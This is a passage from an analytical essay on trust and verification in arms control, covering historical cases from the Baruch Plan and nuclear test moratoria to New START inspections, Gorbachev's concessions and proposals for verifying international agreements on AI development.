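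Scharre and Lamberth call the balloon ban short-lived. Italy and Germany complied with the original ban while bombing from the air was hardly practical, then declined to renew it once the technology improved, so neither violated the renewed version. A rival that relied on their perfect compliance record in 1905 would have badly misjudged what they would do a few years later.

Armies used gas widely in the First World War, despite the 1899 Hague conference's ban on gas-filled projectiles. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks of gas but hardly used them in battle. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the change mainly to what armies had learned. In 1915, nobody knew how useful gas would be. Both sides were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and Germany feared that France would use gas first, perhaps partly because American newspapers had mistakenly reported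 on a French gas shell. Germany released its gas from canisters, which the 1899 ban did not mention. By 1939, governments knew that using gas would bring retaliation and more suffering without winning the war. Japan did use some against China, which had no chemical weapons.

Suspicion may rise merely because governments believe a weapon could be decisive. They abandoned restraint over gas when its value was uncertain, and showed more restraint once they learned that its value was small.

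Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to control weapons from ancient India to the present and concluded that a weapon's military value matters most to whether they succeed. States have mostly banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also far more useful. Successful bans often cover weapons that are not particularly effective, such as bullets that leave glass fragments in the body. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof had earlier found that effective weapons are hard to regulate.

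Scharre and Lamberth list other conditions that help, including a simple rule, few parties and some way to see whether others comply. They don't claim that states never limit useful weapons. Their survey has a weakness as a test of the argument, because a weapon tends to look valuable in hindsight if its ban failed, which makes its military value hard to judge independently. The history of gas is better evidence, since opinions about one weapon changed and states' behaviour changed with them.

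### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Violators would face punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to block it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

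The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, before anyone had agreed on a system of control. Neither government would take the first step. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its weapons without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

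In the second formula, each side thought L was very large. Even if the Soviet Union had accepted American assurances, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. Truman already believed that the Soviet Union did not keep its agreements, but even a good Soviet record might not have persuaded him to give up the only atomic bombs in the world.

To reduce this risk, the American report behind the plan had proposed spreading the international authority's plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would then alert the others without gaining a great lead. In the first formula, this would lower w, the cheater's chance of winning before anyone could respond. Baruch's version put much more emphasis on punishment, which matters only if the victims are still strong enough to carry it out.

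Fearon describes a similar difficulty in Finland's refusal in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. A state that concedes a source of power to a rival is less able to make the rival keep its side of the bargain.

The UN commission approved the American plan at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The first Soviet reactor had started up a few days earlier, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

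The case fits the argument, but it doesn't prove that fear of being exploited caused the failure. Stalin had ordered an intensive bomb programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan that stopped it. Many American leaders were also reluctant to give up their monopoly. Either government may have preferred being the only nuclear power to a world without the bomb. If so, no level of confidence that the other would comply could have secured an agreement.

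### The test moratorium

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union conducted two more tests after the talks opened, then stopped. The three governments observed the moratorium for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

This limited cooperation was possible partly because a breach would not have been fatal. All three already had nuclear weapons, a few secret tests would not have disarmed any of them, and each could resume testing if another did. Seismic stations could also detect most large explosions. In the second formula, L was small enough for them to accept quite a lot of doubt.

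The commitments were also weak. In December 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. During the moratorium, American scientists secretly ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which US officials did not count as weapons tests.

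On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. It conducted more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that tests would resume, overruling the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who objected. So the Soviet Union had been preparing a large series of tests while still observing the moratorium.

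A government watching only for explosions would have seen almost three years of Soviet restraint and little warning that it was about to end. The United States was less prepared and resumed testing, underground, two weeks after the Soviet series began. But the Soviet tests did not give Moscow a decisive lead. Despite the Soviet Union's recent conduct, Britain and the United States signed a treaty with it in August 1963 that banned all but underground nuclear tests, though American military leaders insisted on staying ready to test in the atmosphere again if Moscow broke it.

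### Are the advantages as large as they look?

Leaders have often expected too much from new weapons. Between the world wars, the Italian air power theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing cities would cause social collapse and quickly end a war. The head of Britain's air force, Hugh Trenchard, claimed that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times the physical damage, apparently without evidence, according to Scharre and Lamberth. In the Second World War, British and German bombing killed huge numbers of civilians, but morale did not collapse on either side.

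The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. While it lasted, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device nine months later. Supporters of the American crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb had feared that the Soviet Union would gain an overwhelming lead, but neither side did.

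If governments regularly overestimate new weapons, their true w and L are lower than they believe, and they may be rejecting agreements that would serve them well. But they act on what they believe. Jervis pointed out that decisions depend on how vulnerable leaders feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. A government also cannot safely assume that its rival has noticed the exaggeration, and a rival that wrongly believes a weapon is decisive still has a reason to cheat.

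History may also be a poor guide to a technology that is decisive. The cases in which a rival caught up show only that those weapons were not decisive for long. They give some reason to be sceptical of predictions of a lasting advantage, but they don't rule one out.

### What if the technology endangers everyone?

Cheating is less attractive if it endangers the cheater too. In the second formula, this lowers T, the value of cheating alone. It also lowers the value of the two other outcomes in which somebody cheats. If cheating by either side costs both of them an extra amount D, the threshold becomes:

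q ≥ (P + L) ÷ (R − T + D + P + L)

With the earlier numbers and D = 20, the threshold falls from 91 to 32 percent when L is 9, and from 99 to 83 percent when L is 99. Rivals that hardly trust each other could therefore reach an agreement if the danger they share is severe enough.

This works only if both governments believe in the danger. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme even though some of the diseases could have spread to its own people. A government may think it can handle a dangerous technology better than its rival, or that the danger will appear only later. It would then set D close to zero for itself. Its rival has to estimate both how great the danger is and whether the other government accepts that estimate. A record of keeping ordinary treaties is little help with that.

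### Why did the strategic arms limits last?

The limits on long-range nuclear weapons look like the best counterexample to the argument. These weapons could have destroyed either country, yet Moscow and Washington largely kept to the limits for decades. Scharre and Lamberth, writing before New START expired, counted the series of agreements from SALT I to New START as successful.

Secretly exceeding a limit on a weapon may not give a state a decisive advantage, even if the weapon is enormously destructive. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, each had enough warheads, many of them on submarines, to retaliate after a surprise attack. If one had secretly built another hundred, it would still almost certainly have been destroyed in return if it attacked, and the cheating itself would have harmed its rival far less than a war.

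Jervis thought that conditions are best for cooperation when a state loses little if the other side cheats, but both sides lose a lot if cooperation breaks down. He found that mutual deterrence came close to this, because neither side could protect itself. The ABM Treaty helped keep both sides vulnerable. A defence that could stop most of an enemy's missiles might have given its owner a decisive advantage. A single radar at Krasnoyarsk alarmed so many Americans because it seemed to threaten the mutual vulnerability that made other arms limits safe.

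Japan abandoned the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s after it came to see their limits on its fleet as an obstacle to its plans in Asia. An advantage at sea could affect the outcome of a war in a way that a few extra nuclear warheads could not.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this distinction to proposals for monitoring AI development. Some strategic arms agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. But a state that expects a lasting and decisive lead has no reason to warn its rivals about what it is doing. A state that expects to fall behind may welcome monitoring, but it cannot make an agreement without the leader.

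## How far can verification replace trust?

A government that can see what its rival is doing has less need to guess at the rival's character. Verification makes cheating easier to detect, so a clean record is better evidence that a state has complied. It also gives the other parties warning, so they can respond before a violator gains much.

Good inspectors make an opportunistic state comply more often because it expects to be caught if it cheats, so its compliance is weaker evidence that it can be trusted. This hardly matters while the inspectors remain, but a record built under close inspection is a poor guide to what the state will do after they leave, as Russia's later breach of the INF Treaty suggests.

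### How soon must others detect a breach?

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to turn a breach into a usable capability. The other parties also need time to respond, so they have to find the breach early enough:

detection time < breakout time − response time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs twelve months to build a banned weapon and its rival needs five months to prepare a defence or a matching weapon. The rival must then detect the breach within seven months. If it has a 20 percent chance of finding the breach each month, its chance of finding it in time is about 79 percent (1 − 0.8⁷). The table shows what happens when the state can build the weapon faster. Its last column uses the earlier formula for when cheating pays, in which punishment that was certain to follow deterred any gain up to 9.

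| Breakout time | Time left for detection | Chance of detection in time | Largest gain that punishment deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months | 79% | 7.1 |
| 8 months | 3 months | 49% | 4.4 |
| 6 months | 1 month | 20% | 1.8 |
| 4 months | None | 0% | 0 |

American governments have used a similar standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, they have called a treaty effectively verifiable if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Officials under Reagan also wanted to catch smaller violations, because ignoring them would be politically damaging. Paul Nitze, who had taken part in nuclear missile negotiations, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty's measures gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

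Trust still affects how much verification a government demands. American negotiators designed the INF and START inspections to guard against elaborate ways the Soviet Union might cheat. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed checks in the 2002 Moscow Treaty because he thought neither side wanted to evade its terms. The treaty did not define the warheads it limited, so each side decided what to count and declared its own total.

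### What could inspectors see under New START?

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check compliance with the arms limits of the 1970s, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The INF Treaty added inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. START then allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, of four types, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

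New START combined satellites with declarations, notifications and inspections. Twice a year, each government declared how many warheads it had deployed in total and at each missile or submarine base. In between, it notified the other when weapons moved or changed status. U.S. State Department slides list 43 types of notification.

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" inspections at places such as storage sites. At the start of a Type One inspection, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation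 Update* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reported 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since the treaty took effect.

Satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, and the inspectors could count the warheads on only ten missiles a year. If a government had understated the warheads on one missile in ten, ten random counts would have had about a 65 percent chance of exposing at least one false declaration. If it had understated them on one in fifty, the chance would have been only about 18 percent. So the inspections worked best against large-scale cheating, which also mattered most militarily.

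The United States lost much of the information it received under New START after Russia blocked inspections in 2022 and stopped sending data in 2023. In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), officials could no longer give Russia's totals or determine whether it had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during 2024. They were highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limit, but thought it was probably close to it for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. They called this a serious compliance concern, though not a threat to national security. They acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty.

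American intelligence could therefore still rule out a large violation. But Russia could no longer show that it was keeping its promise to observe the limits. It may have kept that promise throughout, but a sceptic in Washington has no reason to trust it much more for that.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed nuclear verification more broadly and found no known major failures in the strongest systems for checking non-proliferation, US-Russian arms limits and test bans. Weaker predecessors had missed serious violations, such as Iraq's. This record is encouraging, but it would not include failures that nobody discovered. Baker also credits these systems with detecting a banned missile. If Baker means the 9M729, the United States did detect Russia's violation, but through intelligence, about five years after the first flight test.

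### Why would an honest state refuse inspectors?

States seldom agree to better inspections, even though these might remove much of the need for trust. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued that inspectors who can prove that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. They called this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state may secretly arm, and another offers it a reward for not doing so. If the second state relies on its own intelligence, a deal can work when:

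δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it fails. S is what the two states save together by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what a newly armed state gains compared with being punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the discount factor, as before. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

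Suppose S is 20, G is 50, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.99. If each round of arming has a 4 percent chance of success, the other side needs about a 6 percent chance of detection per round. If the chance of success doubles to 8 percent, the required chance of detection rises to about 12 percent.

A state can reassure a rival by admitting inspectors, but only up to a point. If the inspectors learn too much, the rival may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The two sides cannot make a deal when the least inspection that would reassure one is more than the other can safely allow.

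Coe and Vaynman also found that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond. With perfect monitoring, the victim would learn of any cheating at once and would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. This result assumes that the deal itself does not slow the victim's response. A state that has scrapped its weapons and dismissed its scientists will respond more slowly than if it had never signed, so breakout time still matters to it.

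The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The United States was meanwhile trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials worried that giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide.

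Obstructing inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Coe and Vaynman went further and concluded that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided war with the United States in 2003. That is harder to believe, because the United States also wanted Saddam gone, and UN inspectors had returned with wide access months before the invasion.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft.

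Better design can sometimes ease the problem. During the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave each side a permanent post at one factory. The Americans also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was the banned type without revealing details of other missiles made there.

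### What if a weapon looks like a civilian product?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked why the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. They examined how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

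They applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The table gives some of their examples.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: spying or limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: close inspections, which states accepted | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

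Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose other military secrets. Weapons that attack satellites are an example. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to ban them between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. American officials feared that inspections would expose their military satellites. During the same period, the two countries agreed to limit or destroy thousands of missiles.

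The Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement found in the dead zone, has no inspectors. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, but the Convention scored only 19. The paper attributes such gaps mainly to the politics of the negotiations, not to how dangerous the weapons were. This is compatible with explaining the gaps by governments' fear of what inspectors might learn, since governments with that fear will also negotiate against inspections. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so small differences mean little.

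Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the dead zone. They thought military and civilian systems would look alike unless inspectors could study their inner workings, and that both would be too widespread and valuable for states to allow that. They predicted "insurmountable challenges" to controlling AI, and suggested that states regulate what others do with it instead of what they build. But other states would then learn of a violation only after it had done its damage. Vaynman and Volpe were extrapolating, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied. They also assumed that inspectors would have to see a state's secrets to check its compliance.

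### How much of AI development could outsiders check?

Researchers on AI verification have tried to avoid that problem by looking for a check like the INF sensor, which reveals whether a rule has been kept and little else. They focus mostly on large projects, which need thousands of specialised chips. Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, checking these chips would be no harder than some problems states had already solved in nuclear arms control. States would first have to develop ways to inspect the chips without exposing the data and software on them. He also advised starting with a limited system and expanding it later, because every strong nuclear verification system had grown out of a weaker one.

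Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, but only with strong political will. Most of the methods they examined still required years of research. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed. Chips that reported their own location would require no visits and might reveal only the general area, but they would need better protection against tampering. Checking what the chips were doing would be harder. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one device for this in less than two years, and that it could be added to existing chips.

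The case for optimism about verification rests largely on physical access, which can often substitute for missing technology. But relying on access worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because the methods states could use soonest are among the most intrusive. Two rivals that wanted verification soon would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings. If they waited for methods that protect secrets better, they would lack strong verification in the meantime.

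Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on interviews with 18 experts and considered projects that use thousands of chips for several months. States would have to confirm that each declared project followed the rules, and that nobody was running an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways of doing this:

- security features built into the chips
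- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Several methods together could give much more confidence than any one of them. If each had an independent, even chance of exposing a violation, all six together would expose it about 98 percent of the time, and the three that need no new technology would expose it about 88 percent of the time. But those three probably share a weakness, because all depend partly on what people inside a project reveal. Baker and colleagues said that nobody knew how effective these three would be. They expected that violators could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. They thought states could eventually become confident in verification, but that many of the tools had yet to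 be built or thoroughly tested.

Even perfect verification would show only that a state was following the agreed rule. A government could prove that it had used less computing power than a treaty allowed and still have built something dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues said that AI changes every six to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to keep its staff, because international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn several times that.

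### What happens after detection?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also wanted unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because states are reluctant to demand them when the suspect has a powerful protector. The American strategist Fred Iklé had raised the broader problem in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when he asked what would happen after a violation was detected. A state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response will not fear detection, however likely it is.

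In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) objected that opponents of arms control sometimes quote the question as though it had no answer, when Iklé had examined several. Iklé expected sanctions to be hard to sustain and to work better on cautious violators than on bold ones. He put little faith in world opinion, because "memory is so short".

Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. If the victim only rebuilds what it gave up, a cheater risks little, because it gains an advantage if nobody catches it and otherwise ends up roughly where it started. To deter cheating, other states would have to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and Iklé doubted that they would be.

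By 2001, Roberts saw more ways to respond to cheating, including specialised treaty organisations, better-targeted sanctions and the UN Security Council. But he also saw new difficulties. In a treaty with many members, cheating by one may threaten only a few of the others. Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Mistaken or unconvincing American accusations had also made allies slower to believe new ones. Roberts thought much depended on whether the major powers would work together. An accused power can use its veto to stop the Security Council from acting.

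The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history is more mixed, since it pressed the Soviet Union hard over the Krasnoyarsk radar but stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it. Its eventual withdrawal was closer to restoring the balance than to punishing Russia, because it freed the United States to build the same kind of missile.

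### Can verification stop a state from leaving?

Inspectors can confirm that a state is complying with a treaty, but they cannot stop a compliant state from withdrawing. New START contained the usual "supreme interests" clause, which allowed either side to leave with three months' notice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017).

The notice period at least gives the other parties some warning. Suppose again that a rival needs five months to respond. If a state gives three months' notice and then needs twelve months to build the weapon, the rival has fifteen months, which is more than enough. But if the treaty let the state build up a large civilian industry that it could convert in one month, the rival has only four. Inspectors could have told the rival how large that industry was, but not whether a future government would decide to convert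 it.

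## Can rivals build a record on purpose?

A state with a poor record, or with none relevant to the agreement it wants, can try to build a good one by making a voluntary concession and seeing whether its rival responds. But a state that plans to cheat later may make the same concession.

### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the best-known plan of this kind around 1960 and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union already copied each other's hostile moves, and hoped they would copy peaceful ones just as readily. In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he suggested giving up some foreign bases, or making the American early-warning system work in both directions to show that the United States did not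 intend to strike first.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from Osgood's 1962 book. A government should be sincere, announce each step publicly before taking it, and invite the opponent to reciprocate. It should vary the steps so that the opponent cannot predict them. It should keep taking steps for a considerable time even without an immediate response, but take larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates. In *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), Osgood argued that earlier American and Soviet gestures had failed because the governments had not announced them in advance or explained what response they wanted.

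On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless other countries did. Within days, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. They signed the partial test ban that August. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Kennedy knew Osgood's book on GRIT. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no further steps when he gave the speech.

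The exchange slowed that autumn. West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and Washington feared losing control of the process because the Soviet Union had begun offering steps of its own. Both sides could still reverse their concessions, so the episode is better evidence that gestures can start talks than that they can create trust.

### How much must a concession cost?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, an idea he developed in a 2005 book. In his model, a trustworthy state prefers to return the other side's cooperation, and an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it. Both lose equally if the other exploits them, but only the untrustworthy state gives up something it wants when it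 cooperates. A concession is therefore convincing if an untrustworthy state would give up too much by making it as a bluff, but a trustworthy state would still dare to take the risk.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, and their payoffs, rescaled, make a convenient example. A trustworthy state gets 3 if both sides concede, 2 if only the other concedes, 1 if neither does, and 0 if it concedes alone. An untrustworthy state instead gets 2 if both concede and 3 if only the other does, with the other payoffs unchanged. Suppose each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. The confidence threshold with these payoffs is 50 percent, so neither would concede if they met only once.

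Now suppose they meet twice, and each concedes at the second meeting only if the other conceded at the first and it is trustworthy itself. If the stakes are the same both times, an untrustworthy state can expect:

conceding first, then cheating: ⅓ × (2 + 3) + ⅔ × (0 + 1) = 2.33

holding back from the start: ⅓ × (3 + 1) + ⅔ × (1 + 1) = 2.67

It does better by holding back immediately, which reveals what kind of state it is. The totals in the table are the same for smaller and larger first steps.

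| Stakes of the first step, compared with the second | Trustworthy state: concede / hold back | Untrustworthy state: concede / hold back | Who concedes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.17 / 1.67 | 2.00 / 1.83 | Both, so the concession proves nothing |
| Equal | 2.67 / 2.33 | 2.33 / 2.67 | Only the trustworthy state |
| Three times | 4.67 / 5.00 | 3.67 / 6.00 | Neither |

In this example, the first step separates the two kinds of state if its stakes are between about 0.67 and 2 times those of the second step. Kydd argued that a suitable range exists however little the two sides trust each other. But the range can become very narrow. If each side saw only a one-in-ten chance that the other was trustworthy, the stakes of the first step would have to be between 0.20 and 0.25 times those of the second, and few governments could measure stakes that precisely.

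Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money. Larger concessions were better evidence that a player was trustworthy. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the concessions when the first step was very small, and nearly 85 percent when it was twice as important as the second. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often after a medium-sized first step, as Kydd predicted. But when initial trust was low, even with a first step of that size, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time. Students playing for a few dollars are weak evidence of how heads of government would behave, though leaders have far more to lose and would probably be no less suspicious.

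### Austria, 1955

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had occupied Austria since 1945. In April 1953, soon after Stalin's death, Eisenhower said the Soviet Union could show good faith by, among other things, signing a treaty to restore Austria's independence. The Soviet Union agreed two years later, and the four powers and Austria signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May 1955. The occupying troops left by that autumn, and Austria declared itself permanently neutral.

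Deborah Larson, an American political scientist, has treated the treaty as the kind of signal Osgood recommended, one that made other talks possible. The Soviet Union gave up a military position in central Europe that it could not easily recover, and in July its leaders met Western leaders at Geneva for the first such summit in ten years. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Larson argued that rivals can overcome distrust through a series of agreements that let each test the other's good faith without risking much.

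The withdrawal also benefited Moscow. A neutral Austria separated West Germany from Italy, both NATO members, and Western troops had to leave as well. So even a hostile Soviet government might have accepted the treaty, which weakens it as evidence of Soviet intentions.

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, examined disarmament talks that failed after the two sides had come close to agreeing on the main terms. He concluded from declassified documents that the United States had not wanted an agreement at the time. A Soviet concession could not have persuaded Washington to sign by reassuring it, because Washington did not want the treaty even with a reliable partner.

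### What did Gorbachev's concessions prove?

Mikhail Gorbachev made a much longer series of concessions. In August 1985, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials called this propaganda and said the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of testing. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The pause had lasted more than eighteen months, but it was easy to reverse.

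Gorbachev's later steps were harder for a hostile government to imitate. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, describe how in 1986 he accepted on-site inspections at the Stockholm talks on military activities in Europe. The chief of the Soviet general staff accused the negotiator who favoured inspections of "state treason". In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to Reagan's missile-defence programme as a condition for an INF agreement. That summer he agreed to inspections of missile sites and offered to eliminate shorter-range missiles too. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

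Wheeler and colleagues found that the United States did not match the Soviet concessions, but did not exploit them either. They think this restraint and his meetings with Reagan persuaded Gorbachev that he could safely go further. On their account, he accepted inspectors partly because he had begun to trust Reagan, so trust came before verification as well as after it.

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, without waiting for the West to act. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, more than 40 percent of those in the countries they would leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*. Units trained to cross rivers during an assault would go with them. Because these units are useful mainly for attack, withdrawing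 them was more convincing than cutting the same number of clerical staff.

The speech surprised Washington. Two weeks earlier, American intelligence analysts had concluded that Moscow preferred mutual cuts with NATO and might try to present a reorganisation of its forces as a reduction (National Security Archive (2018)). A former NATO commander called the announcement the most significant step since the alliance was founded. A British minister welcomed it, but told Parliament that the Warsaw Pact would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from about three times (Hansard (1988)). The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that a shrinking pool of recruits was already making it hard for Moscow to maintain such a large force.

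Western leaders changed their minds at different times. Margaret Thatcher said in 1984 that she could do business with Gorbachev. By mid-1988, Reagan was saying that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. But George H. W. Bush, who succeeded him in January 1989, ordered a policy review. His adviser Brent Scowcroft feared that an early summit would only help Soviet propaganda. Bush did not hold a summit with Gorbachev until that December, after Moscow had let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall.

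Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, compared the timing of American leaders' belief that the Cold War was ending with changes in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics. Their belief followed domestic reform most closely. They wanted to see that Gorbachev held liberal values and that new institutions would protect those values. So his concessions may have mattered less than signs that the Soviet Union was becoming a different kind of state.

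People also differ in how readily they accept reassurance. In survey experiments on the 2015 Iran deal, described in *Price of Peace* (2020), costly signals mostly changed the minds of Americans who needed the least reassurance.

### Was the Soviet Union simply running out of money?

*The End of the Cold War*, a chapter by the political scientist Sebastian Rosato, offers an alternative explanation for why the Soviet Union gave up weapons. It argues that neither side came close to trusting the other and that the Soviet Union stopped competing because it could not sustain the effort.

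Soviet leaders partly agreed. In a Politburo meeting record from the National Security Archive (1988), Gorbachev complained that Western conservatives dismissed his initiatives as "forced steps", but admitted there was "some grain of realism in this". His colleague Yegor Ligachev said the country needed disarmament "most of all" because military spending was holding back the economy.

Economic weakness makes a concession less convincing, because a government may plan to rearm once it can afford to. But weakness does not fully explain Gorbachev's choices. Wheeler and colleagues argue that his main competitors for the leadership in 1985 would probably have continued the confrontation despite the same problems. A government that only wanted to save money could also have cut its forces without admitting foreign inspectors. Weakness probably made concessions attractive, and Gorbachev's own views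 help explain why he chose such reassuring ones.

But even his concessions were a poor guide to Soviet conduct in other fields. In November 1988, he warned the Politburo that publishing the true size of Soviet military spending would ruin the new foreign policy. The secret biological weapons programme also continued, so a Western government would have been wrong to infer from the missile cuts that Moscow was now keeping all its treaties.

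### Can small steps prepare for large ones?

The main objection to GRIT is that small steps show reliability only when little is at stake. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's point that nothing in GRIT ensures a partner will stay trustworthy when the stakes and temptation rise. An opportunist may take every early step to exploit the trust later, as in Sobel's model.

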